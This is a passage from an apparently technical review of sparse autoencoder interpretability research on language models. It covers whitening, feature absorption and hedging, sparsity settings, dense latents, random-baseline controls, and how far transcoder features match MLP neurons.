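The benefit of whitening probably comes from rescaling the axes rather than from removing correlations between the input coordinates. An SAE can undo any rotation of its inputs by rotating its encoder and decoder directions, so a rotation to uncorrelated axes should make no difference, apart from Adam's sensitivity to the choice of coordinates. Rescaling matters because it changes how the L1 penalty treats different directions. Before whitening, a direction with little variance incurs a small penalty even if it is active on every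 input, because its values are small. After whitening, all directions have the same variance, so only the shape of the distribution can make the penalty smaller for one than for another. In the paper's two-dimensional simulation, the sparsest directions lined up with the true features only after whitening.

Whitening reduced explained variance by about 5% for both types of SAE, but this loss may be less serious than it sounds. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that a single direction, the first principal component, accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models. Explained variance in these layers therefore mostly measures how well the SAE reconstructs that direction. For example, their SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance in all other directions.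 Whitening raised the total error in all four models they tried it on, but the error outside the main direction barely changed in three of them and fell from 32% to 20% in Qwen.

Researchers can also remove correlations between layers. In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) predict a later layer's activations from an earlier layer's with a linear map, then train the later layer's SAE only on what the map doesn't predict. In Pythia-1.4B, this reduced the average cosine between a decoder direction and its nearest neighbour from 0.222 to 0.189 when 80 latents were active. Sparse probing with five latents also improved, by up to 0.03, although the SAEs explained less of the variance. Their loss didn't penalise overlapping directions, so the lower cosines suggest that some of the redundancy in ordinary SAEs comes from information that earlier layers pass on.

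### Why merging features can be cheaper than separating them

A sparsity penalty also reduces correlations between latents, but it can do this by merging features. Suppose two features have orthogonal unit directions f₁ and f₂ and always appear together at strength 1, so that x = f₁ + f₂. An SAE can reconstruct x perfectly with one latent for each feature or with a single merged latent.

| Solution | Decoder directions | Values | L1 cost | Active latents |
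|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | f₁ and f₂ | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| One merged latent | (f₁ + f₂)/√2 | √2 | 1.41 | 1 |

A latent that merges two features incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than two separate latents, whether the penalty depends on the size of the values or on the number of active latents. If the features always occur together, merging them hardly matters, because nothing in the activations distinguishes them. But merging can also lower the overall training loss when the features sometimes occur apart.

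Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, describes an SAE with three latents and three features, two common and one rare. The SAE could learn one latent for each feature, or it could ignore the rare feature and use the third latent for the two common features occurring together. With an L1 penalty of λ = 0.1 and every feature at strength 1, the second option gives a lower loss if the common features occur together more than about 16 times as often as the rare feature occurs. This can happen even if the common features are independent. If each appears on a tenth of tokens, they occur together on one token in 100, so a rare feature that appears on fewer than about one token in 1,600 would lose its latent.

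### Absorption lowers correlation and raises overlap

Absorption, as with the "pig" and "mammal" latents, follows from the same arithmetic. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *A is for Absorption* with four orthogonal features in 50 dimensions and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. They then made one feature, present on 5% of inputs, appear only alongside a more general one, present on 25%. The general feature's latent stopped firing whenever the specific feature was present, and the specific latent's decoder direction mixed the two. The features were orthogonal, so interference can't explain this failure.

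If both latents worked correctly, their correlation would be 0.40, the same as the correlation between the features. Once absorption is complete, the latents never fire together, and their correlation falls to −0.11. But the cosine between their decoder directions rises from 0 to 0.71, assuming the mixture is equal. Someone looking only at the correlation would think the SAE had separated the features better. *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* (2026), for example, includes a loss term that pushes the correlations between units towards zero, which would penalise the correct solution here.

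The same thing happens in language models. In one public SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a latent that appeared to detect words starting with S didn't fire on "short". A second latent, for variants of "short", fired instead. The second latent's decoder direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with a classifier's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the first latent's, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S". Removing the second latent had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter. After the researchers took out its "starts with S" component, removing the rest of the latent had no significant effect.

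They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. Autointerpretation scores mostly don't detect it, because they measure specificity much better than sensitivity.

### Penalising overlap instead

Merging and absorption both leave latents with overlapping decoder directions, so Till proposed adding a penalty on the overlap. In *OrtSAE*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) tested a version that takes little enough compute to use on large SAEs. At each training step, they divide the latents into random groups and find each latent's highest cosine similarity with another latent in its group. They then add the average of the squared similarities to the loss.

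They compared the result with an ordinary BatchTopK SAE and with a Matryoshka SAE, a set of nested SAEs in which the first few latents have to reconstruct the activation without the rest. This discourages general latents from developing gaps. The table gives results for layer 20 of each model, with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 70.

| Model | SAE | Average cosine with nearest neighbour | Absorption | Explained variance |
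|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 0.354 | 0.220 | 0.843 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Matryoshka | 0.148 | 0.015 | 0.811 |
| Gemma 2 2B | OrtSAE | 0.112 | 0.095 | 0.836 |
| Llama 3 8B | BatchTopK | 0.327 | 0.148 | 0.769 |
| Llama 3 8B | Matryoshka | 0.149 | 0.022 | 0.722 |
| Llama 3 8B | OrtSAE | 0.107 | 0.070 | 0.762 |

The penalty more than halved absorption in both models and reduced explained variance only slightly. In the main experiments, on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, absorption fell by 65%. In one example from that layer, an ordinary SAE's latent for the word "Queen" corresponded to a combination of two OrtSAE latents, one for the word and one for royal titles. But the average latent was no easier to describe, since autointerpretation scores were about the same as for ordinary SAEs. Sparse probing and RAVEL scores were also about the same.

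The table also shows that less overlap doesn't always mean less absorption, since Matryoshka SAEs had more overlap than OrtSAE but much less absorption. Random directions, which represent nothing in particular, would overlap even less, with an average nearest-neighbour cosine of about 0.09 in Gemma's residual stream.

Real features might also overlap, and if they do, forcing their latents apart would distort them. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) therefore proposes a weaker condition, which separates the levels of a hierarchy, such as "animal" and "dog", but lets features on the same level overlap. To do this, its SAE uses matching pursuit, in which each new latent explains only what the earlier ones left over.

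In *Beyond Sparsity*, Pan, Wang and Lei reduced redundancy without explicitly penalizing overlap. They randomly set parts of the SAE's input to zero during training and had it reconstruct the original activation. This "denoising training" is different from suppressing interference. In standard TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, they found that only 85% of latents were unique. For instance, two latents could both detect words ending in "-ing" and each get a reasonable autointerpretation score. With added noise, the latents covered a wider range of directions and meanings, and their scores didn't fall. Since these scores ignore duplication, the dictionary as a whole can become more informative even if its average score stays the same.

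### What happens when an SAE has too few latents

Absorption gets worse as SAEs get wider, but in narrow SAEs, correlations between features can distort a latent's direction. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call this hedging. In *Feature Hedging*, they trained an SAE with a single latent on two orthogonal features. When the features were independent, the latent learned one of them correctly. When the second feature appeared only alongside the first, the latent's direction tilted towards the second, and when the features tended not to occur together, it tilted away from the second.

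The reconstruction loss explains the tilt. In their hierarchical example, the first feature appears on 25% of inputs, and a fifth of those also contain the second. A latent that represents only the first feature misses the second, which gives an average squared error of 0.05. Tilting the latent's direction to f₁ + 0.25f₂ (rescaled to length one) reduces the error to 0.038. This is close to the best possible tilt and about the amount the researchers observed. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help, because the tilted latent fires no more often than the correct one.

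To look for hedging in language models, researchers added 64 latents to trained SAEs and continued training. If an old latent's decoder direction had included part of a missing feature's direction, it should lose that part once a new latent represents the feature. They measured how much the old decoder directions moved along the new ones, beyond the amount expected for random directions. In Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much worse in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but still present at 65,536. In one case, a new latent represented stylesheets in web pages, and the old latent that lost the largest component along its direction was one for "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link to stylesheets.

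Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption, but their narrow inner SAEs increase hedging. Hedging adds some of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder, while absorption subtracts it, so the two can partly cancel out. Giving each inner SAE 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one improved sparse probing while keeping absorption low. The researchers don't expect any single weighting to work for every feature.

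### What happens when too few latents can be active

An SAE can have enough latents for every feature and still mix features together if its L0 is wrong. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) created data with five orthogonal features, an average of two of which were active at a time. The first feature was correlated with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. They then started a second SAE at this correct solution but trained it with an L0 of 1.8. Training moved it away from the solution, and the latents for the other four features each took on part of the first. When the correlations were negative, these latents took on a negative part of it instead. In a language model, a latent for French poetry could similarly contain a small negative component of a Harry Potter feature.

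In a larger experiment with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, setting the SAE's L0 to 5 affected every latent, while setting it to 18 left many of them correct. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a reconstruction error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built from the true features. Researchers commonly compare SAEs by reconstruction error at equal sparsity, which here would lead them to choose the trained SAE over the one with the true features.

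The average cosine between decoder directions was one useful guide to the true L0 in this experiment. This makes sense when the true features are orthogonal, because any mixing then makes the decoder directions overlap, but it is less clear that it would work for real features. For Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso relied mainly on how strongly decoder directions project onto arbitrary activations, and the L0 this suggested coincided with the best sparse probing results. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs are too sparse. Autointerpretation results might instead favor sparser SAEs, since Smith and colleagues found that frequency-weighted scores usually fell as more latents became active.

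### Some of the signal isn't sparse

Sparsity is a basis for choosing between rotations only if the features are sparse. Many SAEs have some dense latents, which fire on more than a tenth of tokens and are often hard to describe. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) present evidence that these latents reflect something in the network rather than a failure of training. They took an SAE trained on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the directions spanned by its dense latents from the activations, and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. Removing the directions spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents didn't have this effect.

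Dense latents often came in pairs with nearly opposite directions. An SAE latent can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. Some pairs tracked a token's position in its sentence or paragraph, which is relevant on every token. Others affected how uncertain the model was about the next token. Removing one such direction changed the model's uncertainty far more than removing the direction of a typical random latent. The network can therefore rely on a dense latent even if nobody can describe it from the texts on which it fires. An SAE that suppresses dense latents to get better scores might lose part of what the network uses.

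Dense signals can also be hard to divide up consistently. Suppose an activation contains a component of length 1 along the main direction that Delisle and Tan identified. One latent aligned with that direction can reconstruct the component with a value of 1. Two latents tilted 60 degrees from it, one on each side, can do the same with values of 1 each, because their sideways parts cancel. TopK doesn't favor the single latent, provided that k leaves room for both tilted ones. An L1 penalty does, because it is 2 for the tilted pair and 1 for the single latent.

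Delisle and Tan tested this on GPT-2 by training SAEs from different random starts. They ranked latents by how much the model's predictions worsened without them. With TopK alone, only 6.4% of the top 50 latents had a close match in another run. Adding an L1 penalty raised this to 94.9%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction error. But most of the top 50 were still only partly aligned with the main direction, so the SAEs still split it across several latents, though in much the same way each time. The L1 penalty encourages an SAE to merge features, but it can also make the results more reproducible.

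### When low correlation is good evidence

Latents that rarely fire will be almost uncorrelated whatever they represent. If two latents each fire on one token in 2,000 and never fire together, their correlation is −0.0005. *MetaSAEs* (2026) reports a median close to this for roughly 209 million pairs of latents. About three quarters of those pairs had a slightly negative correlation, which the paper attributes to sparse activations in a large dictionary. So if latents are less correlated than neurons, it may be only because they fire less often.

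Low correlation between latents is stronger evidence of better features if their decoder directions don't overlap either, which rules out the usual form of absorption. The evidence is also stronger if the SAE improves on something its loss didn't directly reward. OrtSAE's lower rate of absorption is evidence of better features, but its low cosine similarities aren't, because its loss penalises high ones.

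Absorption and hedging change the directions an SAE learns, which complicates the modest reading that decorrelation is a clean-up that leaves directions mostly unchanged. The strong reading, that the new directions are the network's features, is also in doubt because in the experiments where researchers knew the true features, the new directions were mixtures of them.

Latents for features that occur together should be correlated, so zero correlation is the wrong target for them. With labelled text, a researcher can check whether two latents are as correlated as the concepts they are meant to represent. Every pig is a mammal, so if the latents for "pig" and "mammal" never fire together, one of them probably misses part of its concept.

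## Would random directions or an untrained network do as well?

Latents' higher scores mean less if almost any sparse set of units would score well. Researchers have tested this with two kinds of control. One fixes part of the SAE at random values, so that training can't align that part with the network's features. The other randomises the network, so that there are no learned features to find. If scores stay high under either control, a high score can't show whether an SAE has found the network's features.

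### A test with known features

Korznikov and colleagues started with synthetic data, where they knew the true features. They generated vectors in 100 dimensions from 3,200 random feature directions, with about 20 active in each vector. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20 to match the data. They then looked for the decoder direction closest to each true feature.

When all the features were equally frequent, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. A BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine above 0.8 with any of its decoder directions. JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also recovered almost nothing. A second dataset was more like real language data, with the most frequent features appearing on about one input in 16 and the rarest on one in 316,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the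 features and the others only 7% to 9%. Nearly all of the recovered features were among the most frequent.

An SAE can therefore reconstruct its input fairly well without finding most of the features. But counting all features equally overstates this failure. The frequencies were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so the most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature appearances, and the most frequent 43% account for nearly 99%. If TopK recovered roughly the most frequent features, it missed little of what was present in a typical input.

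TopK's near-perfect result with equal frequencies also shows that the data contained enough information to find the features, so the other designs failed in training. BatchTopK's much worse result is surprising because the two designs are so similar. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its stricter limit on how many latents can be active on each input. They found no such advantage on real activations and conclude that it was an artefact of the simplified data. The other designs' failure could also be an artefact of that data.

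They repeated the test on *SynthSAEBench*, where features are correlated and form hierarchies. With 100 active latents, the average cosine similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.83 for TopK and 0.38 to 0.50 for the three other designs. Chanin trained the same three on this benchmark and got averages of at least 0.56, though on a more lenient measure that matches only one feature to each latent. How much an SAE recovers may depend heavily on how researchers train it.

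### Freezing parts of the SAE

For real activations, where nobody knows the true features, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions:

- A **frozen decoder** keeps its random starting directions throughout training. The encoder still learns when each latent should fire.
- A **soft-frozen decoder** can move, but each direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start. The encoder is again free to learn. The researchers chose this version after seeing that ordinary decoder directions stay near their starting points early in training.
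- A **frozen encoder** keeps its random directions, so training can adjust only the thresholds and the decoder.

These SAEs were trained on the residual streams of Gemma 2 2B (73,728 latents) and Llama 3 8B (131,072 latents). The table shows averages over three runs for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma, with an L0 of 160. Guessing would score 0.5 on probing. Editing is measured with the RAVEL test, where a successful edit makes the model, for example, place Paris in Japan but still answer that people there speak French.

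| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72), but no single baseline matches them on all three. The probing score comes from the frozen decoder, which does much worse than a trained SAE at editing, and the editing score comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which does worse at probing.

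The fully frozen versions also reconstruct the activations much less accurately. Among JumpReLU SAEs on the same layer, the one with a frozen decoder explained 0.58 of the variance, compared with 0.85 for the trained SAE. In Llama, no fully frozen SAE explained more than 0.47, while the trained ones explained about 0.81.

In the researchers' own significance tests, trained SAEs also did significantly better than the baselines across both models, in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for single-latent probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three runs of each SAE, a test can easily miss a real difference, so the remaining comparisons don't show that the baselines are as good as the trained SAEs.

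Some of the smaller gaps could be noise. Chanin estimates that two single-latent probing scores must differ by at least 0.035 for one comparison to be reliable, and the trained SAE leads the frozen decoder by only 0.029. With five latents, the threshold is 0.012 and the lead is 0.052, so this more precise test clearly favours the trained SAE.

### How random is a soft-frozen direction?

A cosine of 0.8 sounds close to the starting point, but it leaves a lot of room for learning. If r is the random start, a decoder direction at the limit has the form

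d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u is a unit vector at right angles to r. Training can choose u freely. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, r will be almost at right angles to any given feature, so u can point almost exactly along the feature. The decoder direction then has a cosine of about 0.6 with the feature, compared with about 0.02 for a typical random direction.

Several latents together can do better still. Suppose four latents all learn the same feature f and fire equally. Their contributions add up to 2.4f plus four random parts of length 0.8, which are nearly at right angles to one another and so have a combined length of about 1.6. The cosine between the total and f is

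2.4 / √(2.4² + 1.6²) ≈ 0.83

Korznikov and colleagues argue that a soft-frozen SAE is extremely unlikely to represent an arbitrary feature. They calculate a probability below 10⁻³¹⁵ that a given direction lies within the allowed distance of any of the 73,728 starting points. The calculation rules out a latent that points exactly along the feature, but every latent can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with almost any feature.

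They also tried stricter limits. The next table adds a fully frozen decoder with the same kind of random start and gives the maximum length allowed for the learned part of each direction.

| Minimum cosine with start | Maximum learned part | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
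| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |

Adding a learned component of 0.31 to a frozen decoder closes 62% of its gap with a trained decoder in explained variance, and about 75% of the gap in editing. This suggests that small learned components account for much of the trained decoder's advantage, so the soft-frozen SAE's success isn't good evidence that random directions are enough.

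Single-latent probing shows no such pattern, probably because the classifier uses only the latents' values, which come from the encoder. Autointerpretation also depends only on when a latent fires, so it is unsurprising that an SAE with a restricted decoder and an unrestricted encoder can score highly on it.

### Are random encoder directions readable?

The frozen encoder is the best test of whether people can understand random directions, because what each latent responds to stays fixed during training, apart from the threshold. Korznikov and colleagues tested the latents on equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages, so guessing would score 0.5. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7, while latents in the fully trained SAE averaged 0.90.

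Even so, 30% is high for untrained directions. The best latents from the frozen SAEs responded to recognisable themes, such as measurements or future deadlines. One likely explanation is that activations form clusters. For any random direction, some cluster will project onto it most strongly, and a high threshold leaves the latent active on little else. If so, thresholding alone can produce an interpretable latent from a direction with no special role in the network.

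The random SAE in Chanin's audit scored 0.694, but on an easier test, where a judge could score about 0.71 by always answering "inactive".

Random directions can also do better on probing tests when there are many of them. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with a concept by chance. A probing test that picks the best latent for each concept will select them.

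*SAE-Audit* (2026) compared SAE features with random directions and neurons on clinical-trial records. For each attribute of a trial, the researchers picked the best single feature on half of the trials and tested it on the other half. The SAE's features had an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 0.40, compared with 0.22 for random directions and 0.14 for neurons. But when a classifier used the features to predict whether a trial would be completed, the SAE beat neurons by 7.9 percentage points and random directions by only 1.8, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A set of random directions can evidently preserve much of the information in an activation even if few of them individually match a concept.

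### When the editing test can't tell the SAEs apart

On layer 19 of Gemma and in Llama, the frozen SAEs came close to the trained ones at editing, but the test could only have shown a small difference between them. In Llama, one JumpReLU SAE with a frozen decoder failed completely, explaining none of the variance and reaching a probing accuracy of exactly 0.5. It still scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE.

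RAVEL averages two scores, one for changing the intended fact and one for leaving other facts alone. An edit that does nothing fails the first part and passes the second, so it scores about 0.5. At these two sites, every SAE scored near that score, between 0.48 and 0.54, so the similar results are weak evidence that random directions are as good as trained ones. On layer 12 of Gemma, where the trained SAE scored 0.720, the fully frozen versions scored clearly lower.

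These experiments justify Korznikov and colleagues' narrower conclusion that good scores on current metrics don't prove an SAE has learned meaningful features. They give less support to the idea that training mostly refines the SAE's random starting directions, because completely random directions do much worse than trained ones at reconstruction, and at editing where the test can distinguish the two.

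### Training an SAE on an untrained network

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the network instead. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared five versions of each model:

| Version | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|
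| Trained | Nothing |
| Randomised, including embeddings | Replaced every weight with random noise of the same mean and variance as the original weight matrix |
| Randomised, excluding embeddings | As above, but kept the trained vectors that represent tokens at the input and output |
| Step 0 | Used the model as it was before training |
| Control | Kept the trained weights, but gave each token a new random input vector every time it appeared |

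Language models described 100 latents from each SAE, and a fuzzing test scored the descriptions. In the largest model, scores for the trained and randomised networks overlapped, while scores for the control were close to chance. Trained and randomised networks differed more in the smallest model, where the randomised ones scored lower. Reconstruction measures were also often similar for the two. Training some of the SAEs on ten times as much text didn't change the overall pattern.

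The randomised networks, like the trained one, always receive a given token as the same vector. The word "papers" therefore produces a consistent pattern in the activations even if the layers above compute nothing useful, and an SAE can learn a latent for it. Several of the sample latents from untrained or randomised models did respond to single tokens, such as "papers", "trainers" and "small". In the control, "papers" has a different vector each time, so there is no consistent pattern to learn.

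Heap and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why random layers might preserve this structure. Suppose the input is a sparse sum of features, x = Dz, where the columns of D are feature directions and most entries of z are zero. After a random matrix W, the activation is

Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed from D to WD, but z is just as sparse, so we can still use an SAE to look for the same features along their new directions. Real networks also have nonlinear steps, so the researchers passed artificial data through a small random MLP. Even data with no sparse structure became easier for an SAE to reconstruct with few active latents. A random network might therefore create some apparent sparsity as well as preserve sparsity already in the data, and the researchers leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

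### Is the scoring method to blame?

Several researchers replied that Heap and colleagues' results reveal a problem with autointerpretation, not with SAEs. Single-token latents are the easiest kind to describe, so an average score can be high even if an SAE has found nothing more interesting. Bricken and colleagues had already run a similar control in 2023, using a version of their one-layer model with random weights. They found many single-token latents but couldn't make sense of most of the others. Autointerpretation did distinguish the trained version of that model from the random one.

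Heap and colleagues' own data support this reply. They measured how widely each latent's activation was spread across different tokens. In the trained network, the spread increased in later layers, as we would expect if those layers represent more abstract concepts. In the randomised networks, activation stayed concentrated on one or a few tokens. Some latents in the trained network responded to a wide range of tokens and still had accurate descriptions, but in the randomised networks, descriptions of latents with a wider spread usually scored worse.

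Heap and colleagues accept that SAEs may capture more from trained transformers than from random ones, but they argue that average autointerpretation scores don't show it. Single-token latents explain why the scores are similar, but anyone who gives this explanation is conceding their point about averages. The same problem affects comparisons with neurons, because an SAE could get a higher average than neurons just by having more latents for individual words.

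*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* traced variation in scores to choices in the scoring pipeline. That variation could also hide a real difference between trained and random networks, but it can't explain why both score far above the control.

Other kinds of test do separate trained networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues cite research on chess models in which SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from the trained networks. They suggest that language is different because its concepts are often sparse in the text itself. A concept such as "serendipitous" is a word that rarely appears in the data, while a useful chess concept may appear often.

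Another test is to repeat the training and see which latents recur. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 that differed only in their random starts. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other runs contained a match with a cosine of at least 0.7, and unstable if at most 5% did. About 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable. On a randomly initialised GPT-2, the stable share collapsed, even though SAEs could still get high detection scores there.

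In the trained network, removing stable latents also worsened the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen to roughly offset the difference in how often each kind fired. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable ones. This fits the strong reading's prediction that repeat runs should agree, at least for about half of the latents.

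Stability is also a limited test. Unstable latents from different runs tended to lie in the same lower-dimensional region, so the SAEs may have divided up real structure in different ways. The random network's stability may have been low because each run learned a different selection of tokens. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, while these SAEs had 16,384 latents.

### Features of the data and features of the network

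Even a stable, readable latent might describe the data rather than anything the network does with it. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes "features of the activations", which help explain the statistical structure of the activations, from "features of the model", which the model's own computations use. An SAE trained on one layer is fitted only to activations, so it cannot directly distinguish the two.

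Suppose a network's inputs contain red and blue squares and circles, and its later layers use colour and shape separately. An SAE with four latents could learn "red square", "blue square", "red circle" and "blue circle", with one active at a time. Or it could learn "red", "blue", "square" and "circle", with two active at a time. Sparsity favours the first solution, although the second matches what the network uses. All four latents in the first solution would be easy to describe and probably stable.

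Sparsity doesn't always favour combining features. If three features from each of two groups are active at once, an SAE needs nine latents to represent every pair but only six to represent the features separately. Apollo Research argues that the sparser solution need not be the one the network uses.

Another of their examples involves an MLP layer with ten neurons that approximates the function x². The output matrix uses only one direction in activation space, the one that gives x². The activations also vary in other ways as x changes, and a method based only on activations can't identify which variation affects the output. An SAE would probably learn several directions that describe this variation, but not the one the network uses.

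The criticism also applies to neurons, since no single neuron in this example represents x². A raw basis isn't a better guide to the computation just because it belongs to the network. Some researchers also reply that a latent such as "red square" is still valuable because it shows which concepts an activation contains, even if the network divides them up differently. Such a latent may be enough for detecting red squares, but it is less useful for changing their colour without changing their shape.

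Apollo Research suggest finding the features a network uses by looking at other layers, gradients or the network's weights as well as one layer's activations. Transcoders do this to some extent, but Apollo Research doubt that the basic version of any public method solves all of the problems they describe. A random-network control can reveal structure that also appears in a network that has learned nothing, but it can't solve these problems either. A trained network may carry information through a layer without using it, and a latent for that information could pass the control.

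## Do the learned features match the network's own neurons?

Learned features can stay close to a network's own representation in at least three ways. They can add up to nearly the right activation, their directions can lie near those of existing neurons, or they can respond to input changes as the network's layer does. Reconstruction error measures only the first, and a small error alone can't support the modest reading. Much of the evidence on the other two comes from transcoders, which have both an input side and an output side to compare with an MLP layer.

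### Low error with the wrong directions

The small language model in *Sparse Transformer* is a useful test case because researchers know exactly which vectors its MLP layers add together. On each token, only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in a layer fire, and each adds a fixed output vector scaled by its activation, which is the kind of sparse sum an SAE assumes. The researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer's outputs and a transcoder to predict those outputs from the layer's inputs. Both had 8,192 units with 8 active at a time, so either could in principle have found the neurons' output vectors.

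| Method | Relative reconstruction error | Average cosine between a true vector and its nearest match |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.038 | 0.465 |
| Transcoder | 0.010 | 0.709 |

The SAE missed only about 4% of the signal, but its directions poorly matched the vectors that produced that signal. In this model's 256 dimensions, the best match among 8,192 random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.23. The transcoder did better in every variation the researchers tried, including other values of k and the BatchTopK and Matryoshka designs. The researchers suggest that an SAE can learn any directions that are convenient for reconstructing the outputs, while a transcoder must also determine from the input which directions to use.

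In ordinary language models, reconstruction also levels off well before the learned directions stabilize. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on different amounts of data from Gemma 2 2B and compared them with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was only modestly worse than the reference, but just 2% of features had a close one-to-one match in it. With 50 million tokens, reconstruction was nearly as good as the reference, but still only 29% of features matched.

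### Splitting a gated neuron in two

Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for neurons among the features of 13 public transcoders, trained on models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families with 1 to 27 billion parameters. These models have gated MLPs, so the researchers first had to decide what a neuron's input direction is. A gated neuron takes two readings of the input x and multiplies them:

a = σ(g)u, where g = w_gate·x and u = w_up·x

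When g is large and positive, σ(g) is close to g, so the neuron's value is roughly gu. In these models, w_gate and w_up are roughly perpendicular. Suppose they are exactly perpendicular unit vectors and x has length 10. If x points along w_up, g and the neuron's value are both 0. If x points halfway between w_gate and w_up, g and u are both about 7.1 and the value is about 50, the largest possible. If x points halfway between w_gate and −w_up, the value is about −50.

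The neuron therefore responds most strongly to inputs in two directions. It adds its output vector for inputs along w_gate + w_up and subtracts it for inputs along w_gate − w_up. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat these as two separate units, so the 10,240 neurons in a layer of Gemma 3 4B become 20,480. They keep only the strongest units on each token, usually 32 to 128.

This split could affect the comparisons in earlier sections. If a neuron takes large positive values on one topic and large negative values on another, a researcher who ignores the sign will judge it polysemantic even if each sign has a clear meaning.

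### How many transcoder features match a neuron?

Shabalin and Piotrowski call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder directions both closely match those of the same neuron. When they plotted the two cosine similarities for every feature, most transcoders had a distinct cluster of features with high values for both. The gap below this cluster was at different values in different transcoders, so they used a cutoff of 0.6 for some results and 0.7 for others. The table shows how much the results depend on the cutoff and on the layers included.

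| Transcoder's model | Share of features, two thirds of the way through (cutoff 0.6) | Share of firings, same layer (cutoff 0.6) | Share of firings, first half of layers (cutoff 0.7) | Share of firings, second half (cutoff 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% | 27% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% | 12% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% | 22% | 55% |
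| Qwen 3 1.7B | 4.5% | 47.1% | 26% | 14% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 11.8% | 57.7% | 46% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.4% | 64.9% | 24% | 34% |

Neuron features are a minority of every dictionary, but they fire more than ten times as often as other features on average. They therefore make up a much larger share of the features active on a sentence than of the full list. With the looser cutoff, they account for more than half of firings in most of these transcoders. With the stricter cutoff, they do so in seven of the 13, averaged over the second half of the layers.

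Features that match neurons are usually more common in later layers, with exceptions such as Qwen 3 1.7B. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that neurons in early layers may be more polysemantic, which would make them less useful for a transcoder to copy.

Among the Gemma 3 models, the share of features that match a neuron rises sharply with model size. Shabalin and Piotrowski attribute this to larger models having more neurons while the transcoders stay the same width. But the number of neurons per layer triples between the 1B and 27B models, while the share of matching features rises sixfold, so part of the increase must come from several features matching the same neuron or from a larger share of neurons having a match.

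Most neurons have a matching feature if the transcoder is wide enough. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, 78% of neurons had a feature with a similar output direction in a transcoder with 32,000 features, and 93% did in one with 256,000. Increasing the width to a million features didn't raise the percentage further.

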